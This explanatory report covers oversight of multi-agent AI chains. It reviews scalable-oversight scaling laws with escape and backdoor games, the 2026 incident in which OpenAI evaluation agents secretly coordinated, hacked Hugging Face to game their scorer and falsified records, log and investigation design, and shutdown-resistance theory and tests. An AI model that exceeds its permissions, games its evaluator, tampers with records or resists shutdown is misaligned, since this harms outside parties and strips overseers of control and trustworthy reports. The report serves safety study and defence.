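Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A person rates an agent's results, and a second model learns from the ratings what to reward. When the results become too hard to rate, the developer first uses the same method to train assistants on easier tasks that help with the rating. To help evaluate a novel, one assistant might summarise the plot and another might check the characters for consistency.

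She judges outcomes with the help of a chain of assistants. This assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it, and that helping with the evaluation is easier still, so that the chain ends in tasks she can rate alone. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment casts doubt on the first assumption, because the reviewers could complete most coding requests but could barely tell whether finished code was correct.

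### Putting numbers on recursive oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Many models played both roles against one another and received a skill rating for each.

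The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's:

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the Guard has a 50% chance. That falls to about 9% if the Guard is 400 points behind and rises to about 91% if it is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once more ability brings no advantage. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw. Results from a simple counting game broadly fitted this pattern.

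The slopes of the rising lines show which side gains more from greater ability, and they differed between the four main games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. Both sides improved with ability, but the villagers improved faster. In Debate, greater ability helped the judges on most question sets but barely helped the debaters. In Wargames, an AI system in an invented company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it and a third model narrates. Only the monitors improved with ability in this game.

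In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a program that the Guard inspects. Houdini gained more from greater model capability than the Guard did. More capable models more often produced a fault that worked, but they did not hide their faults better.

Engels and colleagues then asked whether a chain of Guards could oversee a much stronger system. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, until the chain reaches the target. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step.

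Suppose a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the first Guard oversees a target 1,000 points more capable than itself in a single step, it is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. If the gap is split into five steps of 200 points, each Guard is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time, and all five succeed 62% of the time. Small steps help a great deal here because each Guard keeps most of its advantage.

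Extra steps make oversight less reliable if a Guard has no advantage over an equally capable Houdini. In that case, when the target is 400 points stronger, one step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, and both succeed only 6% of the time. The Guard's chance at each step stays below 50% however small the step, so each added step lowers the chance that all of them succeed. A firm should therefore find out whether its supervisors have an advantage over equally capable workers before it adds levels to the chain.

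For a target 400 points more capable than the first Guard, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is much higher than the others but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. All the rates fall further as the target gets stronger.

These estimates are rough and come from games rather than real supervision. The models played Houdini because a prompt told them to, and the faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and calculated the results for chains from them, so they did not observe how an error at one step affects the next. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that help or hurt oversight. Chatbot Arena ratings measure what voters like, which is not quite the same as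 ability.

In Cuadron and Gupta's later results, reviewers judged code written by all ten models, including weaker ones, and still did little better than chance overall. Keeping the gap between supervisor and worker small is not enough if the supervisor has no good way to check the work.

### What summaries leave out

Every level of the payment firm's chain also shortens the reports it receives. Suppose a worker reports that its refund tests pass, but that it could not test refunds above $200 because the test account does not allow them. Its supervisor reports only that the refund tests pass, and the coordinator reports that all ten parts of the software have passed their tests. Both omissions are reasonable in a short report, but the person in charge never receives the one detail that bears on her decision about the refund limit.

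A summary also hides how often "complete" is wrong. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, agents submitted a faulty request as finished in roughly 3% to 6% of cases, even before earlier mistakes began to affect the work. If 5% of workers' completion reports are wrong, independently of one another, a supervisor's statement that all ten of its workers finished correctly is true 60% of the time. The coordinator's statement about all 100 workers is true 0.6% of the time, even if no agent lies. It would be more useful for the coordinator to report that all 100 workers said they had finished, an independent test confirmed 70, and the other 30 are unverified.

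Detail also matters in the feedback passed down to the agent doing the work. Cuadron and Gupta told two models that their work had failed, without saying why, and let them try again up to eight times. The share of mistakes the models repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little gain after the fourth attempt. Telling them once which tests had failed helped about as much as rejecting their work three times without explanation. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that the verdict should go directly to the agent that did the work, not only to the agent that delegated it.

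False alarms do little harm when the supervisor sends work back to the worker. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one correct piece of work in ten at random, the share of chains that agents completed fell by at most 2 percentage points, because the agents almost always left the code working. A supervisor can therefore send work back to a worker readily and be more selective about what it sends to the person, whose attention is scarcer.

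### Different models, human samples and agents that ask

If similar models overlook the same problems, a firm might use different models at different levels, but choosing them from different suppliers may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07.

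The small models were much less accurate, choosing the wrong answer about a third of the time, but adding one of them to a strong monitor could still help more than adding a second leading model. If a strong monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a weak one misses 34%, with a correlation of 0.07 between their errors, about 4.4% of harmful actions get past both, compared with 6% for the two strong monitors. But if the weak monitor also wrongly flagged 34% of harmless actions, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms an hour. The payment firm could use it only on a short list, such as the 48 irreversible actions it might expect each hour, where it would raise about 16.

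More independence does not always produce a better verdict, either. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading and five small models into a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. The panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Mixed monitors are therefore better at raising doubts for someone to investigate than at settling a question by vote. An ordinary program that blocks any refund above $200 is even more independent, because it does not share a language model's blind spots.

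A person who samples the workers' records directly gets evidence that has not passed through the supervisors. The sample will still miss most rare harm, but it can show her how often completion reports are wrong. She should choose the sample herself, because a coordinator that chose it could leave out the same things it leaves out of its summaries.

To measure how well the supervisors detect rare harm, the firm can plant harmful actions in a sandbox, as it might for its human reviewers. AI supervisors work quickly, so the test can be large. With 400 planted actions, a measured catch rate of 90% would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The planted actions should look like ordinary work, because a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. People still need to review samples for the judgements that are hardest to test this way, such as whether an instruction should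 exist at all.

Workers could also report their own doubts. William Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford have modelled this as a cooperative game, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI*. The agent learns when to check in with a person and when to act alone, and the design aims to ensure that the agent's greater independence never leaves the person worse off. For AI systems that a user did not build and does not fully trust, they propose a second framework that uses pools of human or AI supervisors. If those supervisors were similar models, their errors would still be correlated.

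An agent that is good at asking for help would save the supervisors much of their searching. The worker that could not test refunds above $200 knew about the gap and could have asked the person about it directly. But an agent asks only when it has a doubt. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, agents declared their work finished once their own tests passed, and those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. A worker whose own tests have passed has no reason to ask for help, so the payment firm would still need a check that the worker did not write.

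## Can people reconstruct afterwards what many agents did?

When the payment firm's checks miss something, the person in charge has to work out from the records which agents caused it and why. Investigators had to do the same on a much larger scale after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how that program worked.

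Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's report covers how the company noticed the attack and responded to it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

### Who noticed the attack

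Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Its staff investigated, stopped the evaluation and found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that when OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI address in its records. The two companies compared their evidence on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began,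 and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its role the following day.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. On 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, after a security alert, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym test were using an internal service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' heavy use knocked the service offline. OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The company then replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

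Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI had useful records weeks before the attack, and some of its staff had read them correctly. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

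The attack ended in stages. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July, and by 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the main model's family. They later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

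### Six days with the records

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. At 30 seconds each, the messages and files alone would take one person about 583 hours to read, or more than 14 working weeks. The transcripts were far longer, with many running to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

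The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which directed agents of their own. OpenAI supplied the API credits (prepaid use of its models) for free, and the work used about $400,000 of them, or roughly $300 per transcript. The investigation had become a supervision chain, in which three people at the top received well over 1,000 pages of reports.

Wijk and colleagues call these AI analysts "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent that had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked another AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the third analyst might have made the behaviour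 sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, so the analysts may have shared some of the attackers' blind spots. The team saw no sign that the analysts lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

The investigators read selected messages and passages themselves, which was slow because a short excerpt often made no sense without its context. They could check some results against known answers. For example, the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes,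 although the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

The investigators also had to find out how much was missing. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They could find the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity, and invited the team back.

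For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The AI analysts now found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely writer of six more. The true share of messages whose exact action they could find could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%, but it was clearly far above 30%.

On its third visit, the team discovered that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI had originally planned for two days on site, and a report written after those two days would have missed the falsification.

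The final report gives a detailed account of how the attack developed and how the agents organised it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent on the message board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but few held back for that reason. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that briefly considered warning a person and none that did.

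Some of these findings are better supported than others. The evidence about who sent assignments is strong because the team could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. The figure of 700 attackers is an AI classifier's estimate. The account of the agents' motives relies on AI summaries of their chains of thought, which may not give the real reasons, and the team had little time to check them. The team relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for the technical details of the break-in. Hugging Face had published its own reconstruction, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

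The agents also left an unusually detailed record because they discussed their plans at length in writing. Investigators would have had much less evidence if the agents had said little to one another.

### Logs that agents cannot change

The team spent much of its effort recovering facts that the operator of a supervision chain can record from the start, such as when each action happened and which agent took it.

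The most basic requirement is that agents can't tamper with the action log. The payment firm should take its list of refunds from the payment provider, not from the workers' accounts of what they paid. A separate logging service should let agents add entries but not change old ones. It should also receive each entry immediately, because records can be lost. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity disappeared from their records when the agents' computing environments reset.

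Someone who breaks into the logging service could still rewrite the log. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint and always gives the same fingerprint for the same text. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(fingerprint of entry n − 1, entry n)

Suppose the log lists refunds of $180, $2,000 and $60. Starting from 1, a toy hash function could multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the refund and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. Someone later changes the $2,000 refund to $200.

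| Entry | Original refund | Original fingerprint | Refund after the edit | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 | 211 | $180 | 211 |
| 2 | $2,000 | 565 | $200 | 759 |
| 3 | $60 | 626 | $60 | 658 |

The third refund is unchanged, but its fingerprint is different. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that it stops matching the stored fingerprints at entry 2. The toy function is easy to cheat, since a refund of $1,003 would also give 565. With a real function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

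An intruder who controls the whole log could also replace the stored fingerprints so that the altered chain matches again. To prevent this, the firm should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor. If the auditor holds 626 and the log now ends in 658, someone has changed it. At 100 actions a minute, sending a fingerprint every minute would leave only about the last 100 entries unprotected.

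Such a safeguard would have helped OpenAI. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered, but they could not rule it out. Fingerprints stored elsewhere would have let them check the older messages. A hash chain cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start or an action that nobody logged, so the firm also needs records from outside, such as the payment provider's.

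### Knowing which agent did what

On the message board, agents chose their own names. On 13 July, one of them admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages. Only the signer's secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with a matching key that the signer publishes. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in the period the team studied. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

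Even a valid signature showed only that two messages came from the holder of the same key, not which of OpenAI's agents held it. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent, and became confident only once they had enough transcripts to trace the messages.

The payment firm can avoid this problem if its harness gives each of the 111 agents a unique identity at launch. The harness should record the model version, the agent that asked for the launch, the permissions granted and the start and end times. It should also do the signing itself, so that no agent can lose its key or use another's. Each agent also needs its own login, because a log that records only a shared login cannot show which agent used it. Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one set of credentials for the internal service.

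### Readable handoffs and a map of instructions

The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". An agent was asking for ideas because it was making no progress with the flaw it had to exploit. A person needs that explanation to understand the message, but other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

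Reid and colleagues recommend that every handoff include a standard form, written for the human overseer, that lists the objective, sender, receiver, task and relevant context. When the payment firm's supervisor asked a worker to remove duplicate checks, the form might have recorded that the aim was simpler code, which of the coordinator's instructions led to the request, and that the refund limit had to stay. If the form did not mention the limit, an investigator would see immediately where it was lost.

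The harness should fill in the sender, receiver and time, because it already has them. An agent has to supply the objective, which may be incomplete or wrong, so the firm should keep the original message with the form.

Software can use such forms to map who instructed whom. The payment chain's map has 110 authorised links, one for each agent below the coordinator. There are 12,210 possible links among the 111 agents, counting each direction separately. An instruction along any of the other 12,100 would be a reason to investigate, even if it looked harmless. OpenAI's message board had no such structure. Any of the 1,200 agents could instruct any other, which gives about 1.4 million possible links.

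A map of orders alone would have explained only part of the attack. The AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as one of their reasons for joining. The team did not check this count closely, but it suggests that most agents joined because of what they had read, not because another agent told them to. The firm's map should also show which agents read which messages and files.

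### Testing whether people can use the record

A firm can have complete logs and still be unable to explain a failure. Reid and colleagues propose that firms regularly pick a finished job and ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have stepped in. The firm would then measure how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took, which handoffs they missed and how confident they felt.

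The accuracy score requires a known answer. The payment firm could get one by running a job in a sandbox and planting a fault in one handoff, such as an ambiguous instruction that leads a worker to delete the refund limit. Reviewers who had not seen the planted fault would receive only the records the firm normally keeps. If they blamed the worker without tracing the fault to the supervisor's instruction, the firm would know that its handoff records or search tools were inadequate. A confident wrong answer would be especially worrying because the firm would probably act on such an answer after a real incident.

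The test should include the AI tools that reviewers would use in an emergency, since nobody will read the records of a large incident unaided. Reid and colleagues suggest tools that search, group and summarise agents' records. The analysts' mistakes at OpenAI are a good guide to what to test, such as whether a tool detects missing data and describes a deceptive action as deceptive.

The firm should also use the same completeness check as Wijk and colleagues. It could pick 100 refunds from the payment provider's records and look for a record of the agent action behind each one. This would take a few hours and could reveal a gap before anyone needed the missing records.

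### What outside investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information an investigator needs to find the cause of an agent's failure. Activity logs should cover what went into and came out of every part of the system, including prompts, chains of thought and the software around the model. Investigators also need to know the exact version of the system and what the developer had recently changed, since an update may explain why an agent suddenly behaves differently. Finally, they need to know what each tool allowed the agent to do, what it returned and what state it was in. At the payment firm, the tool information would show that the test account did not allow refunds above $200.

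Much of this information is private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues propose putting the less sensitive parts in an incident report and having companies keep the rest for investigators who ask for it. Public accounts often have too little detail to explain a failure. Ezell and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose confidential data. Public notices described what could happen but left out the details needed to understand why the agent complied.

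Companies also have to keep the records long enough. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a rule violation. They recommend a default period that a company can extend for an investigation, and longer storage for riskier work. At OpenAI, the internal team made its observation on 26 May, and the outside team arrived 64 days later, on 29 July. A strict 30-day limit would have destroyed the earliest evidence before the investigators could ask for it.

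For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to be able to rerun events on the same model with the same settings. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant they could not test, for example, whether the agents would have behaved differently if they had been given tasks they could solve.

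### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the dates that the outside team could examine. The agreed period began on 26 June, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from those days. The investigation therefore excluded the agents' use of message boards in May and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the company's safeguards and its response. The agreement did not cover three questions that METR had earlier said such an investigation could ask: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

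OpenAI investigated the last of them itself by reviewing one of the training runs behind the main model. It found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, while the more serious kinds rose sharply. The outside team did not check this finding and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' chains of thought, while the team's private version had more than 100, and it removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Readers have to trust the outside team on this, which is better than having to trust OpenAI.

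METR took no payment, and its investigators praise OpenAI for answering questions and supplying more data on request. But they also disclose that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who need a company's invitation will face this conflict of interest unless a law gives them a right to the records.

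The payment firm has an advantage here because it can agree on terms with its AI suppliers before anything goes wrong. Its contract could let an auditor choose the dates and the sample, and set how long the supplier must keep the logs. It could also allow the supplier to remove trade secrets only if the auditor may publish a statement on whether the removals affected the findings.

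## Do AI agents stop when they are told to?

Records help people after an incident, but during one the person in charge of the payment software needs her 111 agents to stop. Shutdown compliance means that an agent stops when an authorised person tells it to. Each agent's model receives a written order to stop as text, like any other instruction, and may either end its work or write another command. An agent that obeys can avoid leaving a refund half finished, unlike one halted from outside.

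### Why an agent might keep going

Almost any task gives an AI agent some reason to avoid being stopped, even if it has no survival instinct, because it cannot finish the task once it stops. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Researchers call staying in operation an instrumentally convergent goal because it helps with many different final goals.

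*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a formal version of this argument by Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter one of two rooms, where it will have further choices. If there are five possible final outcomes, including shutdown, and the agent's goal is equally likely to favour any of them, shutdown is the best choice for one goal in five. With 100 outcomes, it is best for one goal in 100. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents which pursue their goals perfectly would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could.

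Developers train real models, so the models' goals are not random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar argue that training may not help in unfamiliar situations. Training settles how an agent behaves in situations it has met, but they show that in a new situation, each goal that fits the training and favours shutdown can have a counterpart that fits equally well and favours carrying on.

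Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this treats all such goals as equally likely. He says that a model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to obey stop orders in many settings will probably obey one in a new setting. He adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying in operation may serve one goal but hinder another.

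He argues against the claim that AI agents would resist shutdown even when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The payment firm has to worry about much smaller failures. The theory gives a reason why an agent might keep going in those cases, but the firm can't use it to work out how strong that reason is compared with a clear instruction to stop.

### What a correctable agent would have to do

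*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It does not manipulate or deceive its makers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent repairs it or at least reports the fault. It creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

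Soares and colleagues then studied shutdown as a simple case. They imagined an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and listed five things the function should achieve:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
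5. Otherwise, it does its normal job as well as it can.

The second and third requirements conflict. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 points to the agent, a requested shutdown is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can expect 6 points on average. If it can cut the chance of a press to 10% by giving up 1 of the points for finishing, it can expect 8.3 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2), so it gains by interfering. If a shutdown is worth 20 points instead, the agent gains by provoking one. Giving up the same point to raise the chance of a press to 90% lifts its expected score from 15 to 18.9. To remove both incentives, the two outcomes must be worth about the same to the agent.

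Stuart Armstrong proposed keeping them equal through utility indifference, which compensates the agent for whatever it would lose in a shutdown. Soares and colleagues found that the version they tested fails the fourth requirement. Because the agent is compensated in any case, it will not accept even the smallest inconvenience to make sure that its helpers can be stopped. At the payment firm, a coordinator of this kind would not delay its work by a second to make sure that its supervisors and workers reliably respond to stop orders.

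The method also rewards an agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 points or nothing, so its expected score is 5. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the coin lands tails, it always scores 10 when the button isn't pressed. The compensation for a press rises to match, so the agent's expected score doubles to 10, although the coin is no more likely to land heads.

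Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements. They also rejected penalising deception and interference, because the agent would still gain by finding forms that the penalties did not cover. Developers do not give today's language models an explicit utility function, so these results do not apply to them directly. The fourth requirement still applies to any supervision chain, because a coordinator that obeys stop orders is of limited use if it launches workers that ignore them.

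### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a reason an agent would want to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

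If the robot acts at once, the result is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If that average is negative, the robot does better to switch itself off. Suppose instead that it waits, and that she permits only good actions. The result is then U whenever U is positive and 0 whenever U is negative. The two approaches compare as follows:

value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

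value of not deferring = max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to the human is never worse than the robot deciding for itself. It is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human will stop it if it is bad and allow it if it is good.

Suppose a worker at the payment firm has written a change to the refund code. The change has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the firm and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the worker applies it without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the worker waits for a person who always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

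This works only if the agent treats the human's decision as evidence about the action. Lightning could also switch an agent off, but it would be just as likely to do so whether the action was good or bad, so the agent would learn nothing from it.

People make mistakes too. If the person decides wrongly with probability p, she blocks some good changes and allows some bad ones:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

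At p = 0.4, this falls to 2, the same as acting without her. If she is wrong more often than that, the agent serves her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

The more confident an agent is, the fewer human errors it takes to remove its reason to defer. If the worker is 95% sure that its change is good, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10p, where p is her error rate, so deferring is better only if she errs less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, she has to be wrong less often than the agent would be if it acted on its own judgement. Her poor understanding of the work therefore both lets errors through and weakens the agent's reason to defer to her.

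Of the two errors the human can make, only blocking good changes weakens the agent's incentive to defer to her. If she lets a bad change through, the result is no worse than if the agent had not asked. Suppose she catches 13.6% of bad changes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command. In the 60/40 example, deferring to her is still worth about 0.54 points more than acting alone, provided she never blocks a good change. If she blocks about 9% of the good ones, that advantage is gone.

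Developers cannot solve this by making agents as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more uncertainty than the facts justify produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which an agent that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful. At the payment firm, such an agent would also send the person in charge more of the requests that already wear her out.

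### When the incentive disappears

The person in the original game knows what the action is worth, but in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), she and the AI system each see only part of the situation. If the system sees everything she sees, it has no incentive to defer to her. This could easily happen in a supervision chain, because the coordinator can read all the reports that reach her and many that do not. The paper also shows that simple remedies, such as giving her more information, can backfire.

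Programming errors can also make shutdown unreliable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built scenarios in which mistakes in the agent's model of human values remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry two years earlier. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. It may learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but because it is not uncertain about the mistaken goal itself, it may resist when the programmers try to stop it from drugging people.

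An agent should obey an emergency stop whatever it thinks of the job. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds this into its version of the game by making the value of obeying a shutdown command independent of the task. If refunds rise to ten times their usual level, the person in charge of the payment software would not want each worker to weigh her order to stop against its unfinished code.

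The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes a different approach, which Thorstad describes in detail. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects from staying on to the one it expects from a shutdown will reliably try to prevent the shutdown, while an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. He therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well however long it runs, but does not prefer a longer run to a shorter one, so it has no reason to delay a shutdown.

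Cullen and colleagues trained small agents in this way to collect coins in simple grid worlds, where an agent could sometimes delay its own shutdown. The agents learned to choose between shorter and longer runs at nearly equal rates and to collect almost as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad objects that agents that choose this way collect less overall. If a short run brings one coin and a long run brings ten, an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets ten, while an agent that chooses each half the time averages 5.5. The gap grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. An agent doing useful work often should prefer more time.

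*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes further and proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control and reached its own off switch, it would press the switch and do nothing else. The danger, which Soares and colleagues described, is that an agent unable to reach the switch might behave badly to make people press it.

Thorstad questions whether developers need such demanding designs, because Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop once asked, especially if the request is a sign that something has gone wrong. Experiments can test whether current models behave this way.

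### Stop orders and unfinished tasks

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the best-known early test, which Thorstad summarises. They gave 13 models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

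The models had instructions to solve the problems but none to accept a shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown came before "literally any other instruction" reduced its resistance to 2%.

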